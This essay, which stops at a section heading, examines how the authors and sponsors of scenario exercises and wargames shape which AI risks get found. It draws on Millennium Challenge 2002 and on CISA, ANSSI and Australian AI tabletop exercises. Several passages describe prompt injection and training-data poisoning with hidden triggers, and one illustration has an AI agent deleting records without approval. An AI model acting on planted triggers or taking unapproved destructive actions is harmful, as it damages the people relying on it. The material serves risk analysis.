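# How the Authorship of Scenario Exercises Shapes Which AI Risks Get Found

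## What a scenario exercise is and what it can show

A scenario exercise is a structured event in which people work through an invented situation to learn from it. Two Prussian officers, father and son, devised the modern military version, the wargame, in the 1820s, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017). Emergency planners now run exercises on floods and epidemics, companies run them on mergers, and governments, AI companies and research groups use them to look for the risks of AI agents. In every case a person or committee, the exercise's author, decides what goes wrong in the invented situation, what caused it, where it happens and what to leave out. Participants will mostly find the risks that the author's scenario allows for, and a firm that sells AI systems may allow for different risks than a regulator would.

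### AI agents, and why people invent crises about them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, such as email or a company database, with limited human direction. For example, an employee at an insurance firm might ask an agent to clean up the customer database. The agent searches for duplicate entries, picks which copy to keep and deletes the rest without anyone approving each deletion. A plain chatbot would have advised the employee on finding duplicates, and a person would have deleted them.

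The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an AI agent roughly as a system that perceives and acts on its surroundings with some autonomy, using tools to reach goals. The OECD reserves the term "agentic AI" for several agents working together over long periods, though the term is also used loosely for any AI of this kind. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) places agents on a scale of autonomy and argues that the risks of full autonomy outweigh the benefits.

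The record of what AI agents do is short, and every new model makes part of it obsolete, whereas an insurer pricing fire cover can look up a century of fires. Military planners face a similar problem because, as wargame researcher Elizabeth Bartels points out in *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016), nobody has data on weapons or opponents that do not exist yet.

*The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) gives the fullest account of why people turn to games in this position. Rubel, who then chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, borrows a scale from John Hanley that ranks problems by how much is unknown. At one end, planners know all the elements and an engineer can calculate the answer. Further along, they know only the odds, either of the starting position or of an action's results. In the next group of problems, the starting position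 is clear but the outcome depends on the free choices of rival players. The far end is what Hanley calls structural indeterminacy, where people understand too little about important elements to put the problem into any of the earlier forms.

The insurer can estimate how often its agent deletes the wrong duplicate by running a trial on ten thousand records. Predicting what the staff will do when they find eight thousand customers missing, with the agent still running and a regulator on the phone, is a much less structured problem. Hanley argues, and Rubel agrees, that a weakly structured problem calls for a weakly structured tool, such as gaming.

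### Who does what

In a **tabletop exercise**, participants in assigned roles say how they would respond to an invented crisis. For example, a facilitator might tell an insurer's managers that eight thousand records vanished overnight, and the head of IT might say she would restore the backup. In the basic form that FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* sets out for American emergency managers, the scenario stays fixed while the group works through a list of problems. In the advanced form, the facilitator hands out prepared messages, called **injects**, that change the situation, such as news that last night's backup ran after the deletion.

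A **wargame** has opposing sides, and the players' decisions change what happens next. One team plays the insurer, and another plays a fraudster who has noticed that the agent follows instructions hidden in customers' emails. The insurer cuts off the agent's email, so the fraudster tries the online claims form instead. An adjudicator, which may be a person or a written rule, determines whether that works. Rubel does not count an event as a wargame if its only data are what the participants said. The UK Ministry of Defence defines the term more broadly and counts a discussion among experts as a "seminar game", as long as the players have to make decisions and then face the consequences.

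In a **horizon scan**, experts list possible developments and risks and sort them into groups, without playing roles. "Agent deletes records" would be one item among dozens, and no one would have to respond to it. The closest equivalent in FEMA's exercise doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), is the workshop, where a group builds a product together and often aims for consensus.

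Scenario exercises have fairly standard roles. The sponsor commissions or pays for the exercise and, in the British handbook, also defines the problem and approves the aims. The facilitator presents the scenario and keeps the discussion on the objectives. The players respond, the adjudicator (if there is one) decides the outcome of their actions, and a note-taker records what people say.

FEMA's handbook gives the scenario to one function within a planning team, which takes its priorities from senior leaders, and the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook has a designer work alongside the sponsor. Neither uses "author" as a job title. Authorship is usually shared, and some of it usually belongs to whoever is paying for the exercise. The author sets the premise, meaning the facts that the scenario settles before play begins and that players may not dispute. Players often see it late. The American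 cybersecurity agency CISA tells organizers to keep its *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) away from players because it contains the scenario. This protects the surprise, but it also means that players first see the premise when they have to accept it.

### How a risk gets found

An exercise finds a risk in a way that makes a difference only if the premise allows the risk, a player raises it, a note-taker records it, the report includes it, and a decision-maker acts on it. At the insurer, for example, the real danger might be that the agent does exactly what an employee asked and deletes files that the law requires the firm to keep.

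The author happens to come from network security and writes that an intruder stole the agent's password and wiped the data, so the managers spend the morning discussing passwords. Wargamers would say that a player who asks "what if nobody broke in?" is fighting the scenario, which Rubel describes as a way for players to hedge against losing. That is probably often true, but asking such questions is also almost the only way for players to raise a risk outside the premise.

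Even if the author leaves the cause open, someone still has to think of the legal problem. The records manager would think of it but was not invited. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that a wargame is only as good as its participants, and that using only officers with the same background may limit it.

Suppose the records manager does come, and mentions that some of the missing files were under a court order. In FEMA's system, evaluators collect data with guides built around the exercise's objectives. If the objective was to restore service quickly, the guides have no place for a remark about court orders. The British handbook recommends a log of lessons that everyone can add to during the exercise, because people forget them by the end.

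Next the draft report goes to the managers who bought the agent. Rubel uses the word "whispers" for results that are subtle or threatening enough to be easy to dismiss. One example comes from a game that the Japanese Combined Fleet staff held before the Battle of Midway in 1942. Somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese ones while they were raiding the island. The plan depended on surprise, there was no time to write another, and the planners seem to have ignored the question. They did not even add search flights in the direction of a possible ambush. Historians more often retell how the umpires brought back a Japanese carrier that American bombers had sunk in the game. Rubel thinks the umpires were right, since a freak dice roll had given a hit to a type of bomber that rarely hit ships.

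Even a finding that survives all this can go unheeded. American naval games of the 1920s and 30s repeatedly indicated that a campaign against Japan would need island bases on the way, but by Rubel's account the navy took many years to give up the idea of steaming straight to the Philippines. A British game of 1905 had more effect. Major General Grierson's five-month simulation of a war between Germany and France showed that shipping the army across the Channel would take 34 days, not the seven the Admiralty had expected. One of the game's designers made sure the results came up in Parliament, and the UK Ministry of Defence credits this for much of the replanning that followed.

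If each risk had a four-in-five chance of surviving each of the five steps, and the steps were independent, about one risk in three would survive all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Real steps are not independent, because the same sponsor may be responsible for the premise, the guest list and the report. Someone who goes back to the notes can recover a remark that was left out of the report, but the notes usually won't include a risk that the premise excluded.

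### Validity and coverage

Internal validity is how far an exercise supports conclusions about what happened inside it. Game artifacts, as Rubel calls them, weaken it. For example, if an umpire reads from the wrong table, every later decision rests on that mistake. External validity is how far the exercise supports conclusions about the real world.

A result that holds inside a game may not hold outside it. In 2000 the Naval War College's annual Global War Game put players on the brink of a war in which they had to act very fast to avoid terrible losses. A small group of experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to decide quickly. The players struck first and won an overwhelming victory, and the judgment afterwards was that fast, networked command was a very good thing. Speed did win inside the game, but Rubel, who observed it, considered the leadership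 play so unrealistic that it invalidated any such judgment. Readers can catch this kind of problem only if the report explains the game's design, which Bartels complains that wargame reports too often leave out.

Coverage is the share of the risks that matter which a set of exercises brings to light:

coverage = (risks that matter and that the exercises found) ÷ (all risks that matter)

Nobody knows how many risks there are in total, so people can only estimate coverage, the share of those risks that exercises find, indirectly. They can compare exercises from different authors or wait to see what goes wrong. Coverage is also separate from validity. Ten flawless exercises about stolen passwords would still miss an agent that deletes court files because an employee told it to tidy up.

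### Exploring, training, testing, persuading

Some exercises explore a problem that nobody understands yet. Others train people, test a plan, or persuade an audience. One event can do several of these at once, but the wargamer Francis McHugh advised designers in 1966 to choose one main aim, either giving commanders experience or giving them information. The UK Ministry of Defence quotes this advice.

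There is decent evidence that exercises train participants. *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance* (Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger, 2013) linked frequent exercises to better preparedness, while a hospital's size and its number of recent training courses made no difference. However, well-run organizations may simply hold more exercises. The effects of tabletop exercises are poorly measured. Players only describe what they would do, and according to DomPrep, a publication for emergency planners, the industry has no standard way to evaluate the results. In computing education, *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024) found that most published exercises did not systematically collect data on what trainees learned.

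An exercise that trains people well may still be poor evidence about risk, because good training requires that the right problem turns up. FEMA has planners set the objectives first and then pick a scenario that lets players meet them. In its larger, operations-based exercises, controllers can send a "contingency inject" when a key player fails to do the expected thing. Rubel describes umpires who start from the situation that the game's objectives require and work backward to what must have happened to produce it. This is a reasonable way to teach, but it makes the events useless as data about how often such things happen. Rubel imagines two games in which a type of warship keeps sinking. One game was about the ship's defenses, while in the other, umpires sank ships so that the staff could practice handling the reports. An analyst who adds up the losses from both games learns nothing about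 the ship. Similarly, an exercise on restoring backups has to begin with missing records, so their absence is not evidence that agents tend to delete them.

Rubel notes that many American government bodies sponsor games to get stakeholders to "buy into" a concept. A game designed to produce agreement is a poor way to find objections, but it can still reveal facts. One such game showed that none of the armed services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defenses to support an early airborne assault.

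### Insights, and the argument about "validation"

Rubel calls the knowledge a wargame produces "indicative." At its best, a game indicates what could happen and which causes might lead to which effects, mainly by letting people see relationships they would otherwise have missed. This knowledge is conditional, and people have to apply judgment before using it.

Practitioners have a rule against treating a wargame as proof. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, tell designers never to claim that a single wargame has validated anything. They were writing about Millennium Challenge 2002, an American exercise after which a senior commander made that claim. Bartels advises using wargames to learn rather than to prove things. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that a game can show that an event is plausible, but not that it is probable.

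FEMA, however, lists validating plans and procedures among the goals of a tabletop. Part of this disagreement is about what "validating" means. In one homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help rather than expect it to arrive. Rubel counts that as unconditional knowledge, since it concerns the rules and would hold in any scenario. The insurer could similarly learn that nobody on the night shift has the authority to switch off the agent. If validating a plan means looking for gaps like these, a tabletop can do it.

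A scenario exercise cannot show that a plan has no flaws left. Anderson and Dilegge accept that a series of games may fully discredit a bad concept, but even a series cannot certify a good one. When an exercise goes smoothly, the plan may be sound, or the author may have written an easy scenario.

Getting the same finding from several games supports it less than one might expect. Rubel describes a large military organization that gave a finding more weight the more games it appeared in. In practice, the system counted senior experts' comments, and the same experts kept being invited, so one person's favorite concern could come to look like a robust result. Rubel advises ignoring the count and collecting the different findings that come out of different games. By that reasoning, five reports that warn of the same AI risk are weaker evidence than they look if the same dozen people took part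 in the exercises behind all of them.

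## How sponsors shape results: evidence from military wargames

Inviting the same experts every year can unintentionally distort an exercise. A sponsor can also change the result directly by deciding what the exercise tests, what may happen in it and what the report concludes. Millennium Challenge 2002, the American exercise that prompted Anderson and Dilegge's rules, is an unusually good case study because the Pentagon has released both its official report and the complaint from the commander of the opposing team.

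### Who tested what

U.S. Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the armed services to fight together, held the exercise from July 24 to August 15, 2002. Congress had ordered a large experiment with both real and simulated forces. The exercise cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members. Live troops took part at nine sites, and 42 linked computer models simulated the other forces.

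The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", an approach meant to win in weeks the kind of war that then took months. Three newer ideas would make this possible, according to the summary of the command's final report, which the Hoover Institution hosts:

- A standing joint force headquarters was a permanent team of specialists, 55 people in this case, who could join any commander at the start of a crisis.
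- Effects-based operations combined military force with diplomacy, information and economic pressure to change what an enemy did.
- Operational net assessment was a database and a method of analysis that treated the enemy as a system and tried to predict its response to each action.

The scenario was set in 2007, in a weak Middle Eastern state where a rogue commander with chemical weapons controlled more than half the territory. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002), the planners probably chose Iran because, unlike Iraq, it would test naval as well as ground forces. If so, they chose the threat to suit the forces they wanted to test.

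Wargamers call their own side blue, the opponent red and the control team white. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) describes a wargame, drawing on interviews with most of the senior officers involved. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led 350 people on the blue side. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led 90 on the red side. Gary Luck, a retired Army general, led the white cell, which managed the game and decided the outcome of each move.

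General Buck Kernan headed the command. His subordinate, Major General Dean Cash, ran the office that had spent two years developing the concepts and had also designed the experiment to test them. Cash described both roles to reporters in a Pentagon briefing published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002).

Kernan chose Van Riper as the opponent because he was controversial and good at fighting. Van Riper also had a grievance from the previous year's exercise, Unified Vision 2001. The white cell had told him that blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although the blue commander had never known where they were. The command then told Congress that the exercise had corroborated its concepts. When Van Riper complained, he got a promise that the next exercise would be honest and allow free play.

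The written plan fell short of that promise. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002) quotes the command's analysis plan, which defined a successful experiment as one that validated, refined, modified or revised the concept. Cash told reporters that he worked hard to make concepts fail and that some had ended up in a pile of good ideas that didn't make it. That may well be true, but under the plan's definition, an experiment showing that the concept was hopeless and should be abandoned would not have counted as a success.

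### The attack on the fleet

Blue opened with an ultimatum of eight demands, ending with surrender. Van Riper concluded that blue would attack whatever he did, so he struck first. He overwhelmed the fleet's defenses with missiles launched from the shore, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, and with speedboats full of explosives. According to Zenko, red sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier. Van Riper thought it took five or ten minutes.

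The attack exposed a weakness in one of the concepts, operational net assessment, which should have warned the blue staff. Cash said it had failed. Van Riper had rehearsed the strike the day before with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft, and blue did not react. Blue's intelligence summary had noted that red seemed to be practicing how to hit a valuable ship with many weapons at once. Cash, who could see both sides' plans, wondered why the staff was missing the signs.

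Luck phoned Kernan with the news. Paratroopers at Fort Bragg and Marines off San Diego were waiting to carry out a real landing, which the simulated war now made impossible. Kernan told the white cell to refloat the ships. According to Van Riper's memo, however, a few ships stayed sunk. The controllers worked out the minimum that blue needed to continue, then ruled that red had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship.

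### What red was not allowed to do

The white cell had begun refusing red's moves before play started. Van Riper recorded each refusal, the reasons he heard for it, and how much he thought it would distort an assessment of the concepts.

| What red wanted to do | The controllers' reason for refusing | Effect on the test, in Van Riper's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lay mines and fire on ships heading for the Gulf | Blue could not revise its orders before the official start | Moderate |
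| Start attacks at night | Too few staff to run the game around the clock | Significant |
| Hide how far the national government backed the rogue commander (refused for the first two days) | Too few people to play blue's diplomats | Significant |
| Shoot down an airliner that was carrying out a military charter | The computer handling blue's deployment was short of memory | Moderate to significant |
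| Use nerve gas if blue invaded the mainland | Out of character; later, the response would need a higher security classification | Significant |

Most of these reasons are mundane, and some are probably good. But each refusal made the exercise easier for blue, and together these defensible decisions produced a different war from the one red was trying to fight, without anyone having to plan a fraud.

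On July 29 the controllers went further and began sending orders straight to Van Riper's chief of staff. In one message, they told red's air defense crews to switch on their radars so that blue could find and bomb them, with any surviving radars to be turned off overnight. They also barred red from firing on the aircraft that carried the landing force. Six days into the exercise, Van Riper told his team to follow the chief of staff and gave up command.

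After that, the controllers wrote more and more of the story in advance. When blue could not gather enough troops to take four islands, the controllers had red script a surrender on two of them. When blue could not find the red general it was hunting, they gave blue his location every day until his scheduled death on August 9.

The worst case is a commando raid whose plan Bell cited on August 1 as a sign that operational net assessment worked. According to Van Riper, the information had come from special forces staff inside the control group, and somebody later reworked the operation to connect it to the database. If he is right, the organizers supplied the evidence for the concept they were testing.

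### How good is the organizers' defense?

Kernan mainly argued that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were a free-play exercise. The command had to examine 11 major concepts and dozens of smaller initiatives, and it had the transport planes for only 36 hours. In a real war, blue would have waited for nerve gas to clear or landed somewhere else, but it could do neither in the exercise, so Kernan ruled out the gas.

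Thousands of troops had given up training time, and sending them home on the fourth day would have wasted it. That was a good reason to refloat the fleet. As the previous section explained, Rubel accepts that umpires sometimes have to work backward from the situation an exercise needs.

Kernan also had reasons to doubt the sinking itself. Real ships had to use designated training lanes close to the coast, and the software copied their positions into the simulated Gulf, where the navy would have stayed over the horizon. The ships' simulated defenses kept shooting at civilian traffic, so the organizers had switched some of them off. Van Riper reports that after analysts found that blue's missiles could not hit air-launched missiles in the model, a retired naval officer removed all hits by air-launched missiles from the count, and blue's losses fell by only one ship. The recount did not correct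 for the fleet's position or the disabled defenses, so the 19 sunken ships are weak evidence about how a real fleet would have fared. The staff's failure to see the attack coming is better evidence, since it did not depend on where the ships were.

The defense does not justify what the command did with the results. The game had to go on because paratroopers were waiting, but that is no reason to treat the scripted part as a test of the concepts. The command could have used the free-play days to assess the concepts and called the rest training, which is close to what Van Riper recommended. Kernan insisted that his staff had preconceived nothing, but in the same briefing he described forcing blue into a raid because events were moving too slowly.

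Van Riper was not a neutral witness either, and Zenko thinks most retellings rely too heavily on his side of the story. Van Riper distrusted the concepts before play began, feared that commanders would soon use them in Iraq, and set out to win in order to expose the concepts' flaws. Bell, who lost the fleet, came away enthusiastic and later set up at least 20 red teams. He seems to have learned a great deal from the exercise, even though it was poor evidence for its concepts.

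### Who wrote the conclusions

Anderson and Dilegge say the trouble began before the exercise. They write that independent analysts in smaller trials found problems serious enough to recommend scrapping the concepts, and that the command then got rid of those analysts and had its own people do the work. Anderson and Dilegge were both involved in red teams around Millennium Challenge, so they knew the people but were not neutral, and they cite no document for this account. They add that contractors outnumbered the command's military and civilian staff for most of its history, and that the contractors were loyal first to their sponsor and their company's manager.

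After the exercise, the command's deputy commander announced that the concepts had been validated. But five weeks later, Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, and that effects-based operations and operational net assessment needed more work. Van Riper had not been able to see the benefits of either of these. The sinking may therefore have had some effect, though Kernan blamed immature tools and still expected effects-based operations to become doctrine.

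Zenko found that the command conceded in its 752-page final report that red's free play "was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", and that the scripting guaranteed a blue victory. In the summary, however, the command calls the exercise "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". An official who read only the summary would have no reason to suspect that the exercise was scripted.

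The public did not get the final report until 2010. According to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability Low Tech Warfare* (2024), an Archive researcher requested Van Riper's memo in 2013, and the Pentagon released part of it eleven years later, after five agencies had reviewed it.

The command thus influenced the results in four ways: it set the question, vetoed events, chose the analysts and wrote the conclusions. Removing one of these influences would leave the other three. The insurer from the previous section could hire an outside team to play the fraudster and let it do anything it liked. But that freedom would not help much if the managers had asked only how quickly staff could restore deleted records, and the firm that sold them the agent wrote the report.

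Vetoes are the easiest of the four to detect because the overruled player knows what he wanted to do. When a sponsor sets a narrow question at the start, nobody has to be overruled, so there may be no general who objects in writing.

### Bosses, players and sponsors

*The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) lists the game director's superiors and the senior players, along with sponsors, as people who interfere with wargames. Downes-Martin, a research professor at the Naval War College with thirty years of wargaming experience, gives two reasons why this interference does harm.

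The first is lack of skill. People who move into leadership rarely regain their old expertise, and success tends to make them overconfident in their ability to control events. Downes-Martin watched a senior leader and the sponsor's representative change a major game halfway through, over the director's objections. The analysts could no longer compare results from before and after the change, and the sponsor lost information that mattered to its objectives. In another game, a retired three-star officer redesigned the play while leading a team, and the director lacked the skill and courage to stop him.

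The second reason is conflict of interest. The physicist David Goodstein found three conditions in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the researchers thought they already knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and they worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. Downes-Martin warns that all three may apply to people with a stake in an important wargame. They fit Millennium Challenge fairly well, since Kernan had called it the key to military transformation before it began, and nobody was going to spend another $250 million to repeat it.

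Downes-Martin's remedy starts with the director interviewing the sponsor in person. The director asks what the sponsor wants, why, why the sponsor doesn't have it yet, and when the sponsor is leaving the job, then writes up the answers in one to three pages for the sponsor to sign. Talking to staff is a poor substitute. In one case, staff told Downes-Martin their boss's top priority, but when he insisted on meeting the boss, the boss flatly contradicted them. If somebody senior still orders a change during play, he advises the director to explain the likely damage, obey if given a direct order, and record in the report who changed what.

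This would have made the raid and the surrendering islands much harder to pass off as results. It does less to address how the question is chosen, since Downes-Martin aims to give sponsors a sound answer to the question they asked.

### A catalog of failures

Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004), in *Wargame Pathologies*, list ways a professional wargame can fail, going through its parts one at a time. The authors came from CNA, a research organization that works for the US Navy, and from the Naval War College. Many of their entries describe things that happened in Millennium Challenge:

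- **Objectives.** Someone has fixed the outcome in advance, so a player who tries to win breaks the game.
- **Scenario.** Players have fewer options than they would in reality, and the game's objectives do not require the restriction.
- **Control.** Umpires wave a problem away and leave no record of having done so.
- **Analysis.** The sponsor declares victory, rejects an awkward conclusion, or loses patience and lets the first quick summary become the only one.
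- **Audience.** Players hold back because they know who is watching or who will read the report.

A biased result is not proof that a sponsor wanted it, because some failures on the list have nothing to do with sponsors. In an essay printed with the paper, Rubel recalls a student wargame in which the players acting as blue air commanders kept complaining about their results. The staff found that the software gave blue's tactical aircraft only 25 percent effectiveness at night. The figure dated from before night vision goggles, and nobody had updated it.

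Rubel is pessimistic about sponsors who do want a particular result. Such a sponsor may do the real planning beforehand, handpick the participants and moderators, and then call a discussion of the finished plan a wargame. He doubts that anyone can fix this while large contracts and careers depend on the outcome. His best suggestion is an inspector general for wargames, who would watch the major ones and publish criticism.

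Weuve and colleagues define a healthy game as one that meets its objectives. This definition is useful to designers but lenient toward sponsors, since a game meant to win support for a doctrine is healthy if it wins that support. They acknowledge the problem, warning that a healthy game in their sense may still have "noxious side effects".

### What the auditors found

Twenty years after Millennium Challenge, Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined wargaming across the US Department of Defense for *Defense Analysis* (2023). They studied wargames from fiscal years 2017 to 2021, watched some in person, and interviewed officials and outside providers.

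Officials said that contractors have a financial incentive to produce results that favor whoever is paying. Staff at one regional or functional command wondered whether an aerospace contractor that ran a wargame was using the game to recommend systems it also sold. An AI company that hosts an exercise about the kind of product it sells has a similar incentive.

Running wargames in-house does not remove the problem. Officials thought some internal teams might be more prone to bias than outsiders because they want to spare their bosses embarrassment. Independence seems to depend more on whether a team can refuse its sponsor. Federally funded research centers said they can turn down a game if the sponsor compromises their objectivity. The Naval War College and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory told the auditors they can resist pressure because their wargamers are outside the sponsor's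 chain of command. Contractors said they keep their wargaming staff separate from their sales operations. The auditors did not test whether these safeguards worked.

The department had no single standard for quality. Its organizations used ten different frameworks, and GAO found 13 common principles in them. Joint Staff officials had no regular system for grading outside providers, and the department had never formally assessed the risks of relying on them. It agreed to do so, but as of December 2025 GAO had received no update. GAO had closed three of its ten recommendations as implemented, all of them about training and qualifications for wargamers.

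Nobody knows how often sponsors change results. Millennium Challenge is famous because it went badly and because an email from Van Riper to his colleagues reached the *Army Times*. Downes-Martin describes games he happened to see, and Weuve and colleagues started from failures they remembered. These cases are good evidence that each kind of interference can happen and of how it works, but estimating how often it happens would require a list of games that includes the uneventful ones. The Pentagon has had a repository for wargames since 2015, but most sponsors don't have to use it, and several of the services' own wargaming officials told the auditors they had never heard of it.

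## Exercises written or hosted by AI and security companies

The officials who told GAO about the aerospace contractor suspected, but had no proof, that it had bent the game toward its own products. AI and security companies deserve the same caution. If commercial interest shaped their exercises, the harm would probably come from an outside attacker rather than from the product, the supplier would escape blame, and the remedy would be something a company sells. Anyone can check published scenarios for these signs, but finding them proves little, because an honest security specialist with nothing to sell might write the same scenario. It would be more useful to compare the companies' scenarios with those written by people who have no product.

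### The first American exercise

On June 13, 2024, CISA ran what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. Its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership for joint planning with industry, led the four-hour event at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia.

More than 50 AI specialists took part in CISA's first tabletop exercise on AI cybersecurity. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reports that 15 companies participated, and CISA named 13 of them, including Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and Palo Alto Networks. All 13 sell AI systems, the computing that AI runs on, or security. Four of them (Cranium, HiddenLayer, Protect AI and Robust Intelligence) were young companies that mainly protected AI systems from attack. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments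 of Defense and Justice also took part, while cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed. CISA's list includes no hospital, bank or consumer group, though the agency promised to bring infrastructure companies that use AI into a second exercise.

Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the scenario was a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. Clayton Romans, the collaborative's associate director, told Axios that it explored "threats we are seeing now". That is a sensible way to choose a scenario, but the choice then depends on who is looking for threats. People whose job is to look for attackers tend to see attacks, like the network security author who blamed an intruder for the insurer's missing records.

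Executives from ten of the companies gave statements for CISA's press release. Robust Intelligence's chief technology officer said that AI applications were becoming high-value targets, and several others also mentioned attacks and threats. None of the ten mentioned an AI system doing harm without an attacker. This fits the suspicion that company involvement narrows the risks considered, but CISA is a cyber defense agency and would probably have chosen an attack scenario even at a neutral venue. Its director, Jen Easterly, also placed responsibility on vendors, saying that developers should make security the top priority when designing AI products.

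Romans said the exercise helped CISA work out whom to call at each company when something goes wrong, and helped the companies work out whom to call in government. A second exercise tested a draft playbook for handling AI security incidents, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA published the finished AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a guide to voluntarily sharing information about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them, in January 2025.

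CISA was already planning the playbook before the first exercise and used the exercises to work out the details, so the playbook is not evidence that the participating companies set the government's priorities. This plan also gave the players little chance to reach a different kind of conclusion, such as that companies should give their agents less access. The four objectives CISA lists concern information sharing, response procedures and incident response plans.

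The scenario has since circulated outside the original group. CISA published it as three modules with injects, discussion questions and "desired discussion outcomes", according to *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, a notice from WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities. A WaterISAC analyst encouraged members to consider using it in their own exercises. The stated outcomes help a facilitator at a small utility who knows little about AI, but they also pass on the original author's idea of a good discussion to people who had no part in choosing the problem.

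### A government scenario, inject by inject

ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, published the moderators' papers for a similar exercise held at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025 (*AI & CYBER*, 2025). ANSSI has no AI product to sell, so its scenario is a good check on how much of the American framing might come from vendors.

ANSSI's *Situation Information file & guiding questions* takes players through six fictional days in two and a half hours. A fictional supplier, NeuralForge, offers an open-source office assistant called Alfred, which summarizes email, searches documents and can send messages on a user's behalf. On the first morning, a researcher finds that Alfred is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. The moderator asks how suppliers and clients could share information about such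 flaws. That afternoon, a trading company, NovaTrade Capital, realizes that it uses Alfred, and the players discuss what signs of an attack they would notice.

On day two, the French, German and American authorities issue an alert, and the moderator asks how players choose an AI supplier and judge its security. Someone boasts on social media of exploiting the flaw. NovaTrade confirms the claim and starts working out what it has lost. Blackmail emails arrive on day three. NeuralForge opens an investigation into Alfred and begins reviewing its other products. On day four, a journalist calls about confidential NovaTrade documents on the dark web, and the moderator asks about crisis management.

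The second half moves to an airport that uses a different NeuralForge system to watch its security cameras. The airport boasts about the system on day five. On day six the system starts raising too many false alarms, then orders a general evacuation after detecting armed people who do not exist. Staff find footage of people waving strange symbols at the cameras shortly beforehand. In the last inject, NeuralForge announces that someone poisoned its training data by planting examples that taught the model to misbehave when it saw a particular trigger. Alfred's trigger was a text sequence hidden in white lettering in a phishing email, and the camera system's was the symbol. The suspected culprit is a state-sponsored group that had broken into NeuralForge's own systems.

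Two AI systems do serious damage in this story, both after somebody tricks them. ANSSI mentions only in the final inject that the airport had authorized the camera system to call an evacuation based on its own analysis. The questions that follow are about protecting the training process and "mechanisms" to avoid a repeat. A player could answer the second by saying that a person should confirm an evacuation first, and an earlier question mentions over-reliance on automated systems. But the moderator notes are again about encryption, access controls and the choice of outside suppliers. If the cameras had mistaken an umbrella for a rifle without any tampering, the system would still have evacuated the crowd, and keeping intruders away from the training data would not have helped.

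ANSSI is harder on the supplier than a vendor might have been. In its notes, it asks whether responsibility for a flaw like Alfred's lies with the original developer, the open-source community or the users, and how to establish liability. But in the scenario, NeuralForge investigates as soon as the flaw comes out and names its own poisoned data as the cause, so the players never have to deal with a supplier that denies the problem or refuses to hand over its logs.

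An agency with no product to sell attributed all the harm in its scenario to an attacker, so the attacker in the American exercise is poor evidence of vendor influence. A simpler explanation is that people who work in cybersecurity write scenarios about attacks, whoever pays them.

### Scenarios without an attacker

Australia's National AI Centre, a government body that helps organizations adopt AI, based its exercises on a different profession's worries. *Test your scenario* (2026) offers three one-hour exercises for groups of three to five people, with no AI expertise needed. In one, a chatbot called Sam starts giving customers misleading information. In another, a recruitment tool raises concerns about discrimination. In the third, an organization submits an AI-drafted grant application with inaccurate claims and citations. The summaries mention no attacker. The centre says it generated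 the concepts with help from AI.

The guide is also unusually explicit about steering the players. It tells facilitators to use the injects as written, leave the core of the scenario unchanged, and redirect any discussion of how the AI works back to governance. For the chatbot exercise, it warns that participants may focus on fixing the tool or "blaming the vendor", and asks the facilitator to move them on to accountability and oversight.

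This is reasonable, because a small business can decide tomorrow who checks its chatbot's answers but cannot retrain the model. The guide also lists supplier and procurement risk among its themes and includes a question about which controls apply to third-party tools. But if the true lesson is that the supplier sold a chatbot unfit for customers and the business should demand its money back, a facilitator who follows the instructions will lead the group away from it. The group can then choose at most three priority issues. The same guidance would look like a clear case of vendor bias if an AI company had written it.

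Companies also publish scenarios to attract clients. Canary Trap, a security firm, describes five on a web page that ends with an invitation to book a conversation about its services. The scenarios are:

- a fake voice call from an executive who wants money moved
- an AI agent that shows users data they should not see
- a prompt injection in a feature for customers
- an AI productivity tool that an employee has connected to sensitive files
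- an AI workflow that produces a wrong or unauthorized result

Only the first and third scenarios need an attacker. In the fourth, as Canary Trap points out, the access came through legitimate channels. The fifth is explicitly about AI errors without an outside attacker. A security firm thus covered more of the ways an agent can go wrong by itself than ANSSI did, the opposite of what the simple version of the suspicion predicts.

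The firm's commercial interest is easier to see in the remedies. Canary Trap says its exercises may connect to six other services, including tests of AI systems, reviews of Microsoft 365 settings and assessments of how easily staff can be tricked. Four of the five scenarios fairly obviously match a service on that list, and the fifth matches none. The exercise questions also cover switching off a feature or revoking a tool's access, neither of which earns a security firm much money, but they do not cover whether the client should have bought the AI system.

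### When the exercise begins with the remedy

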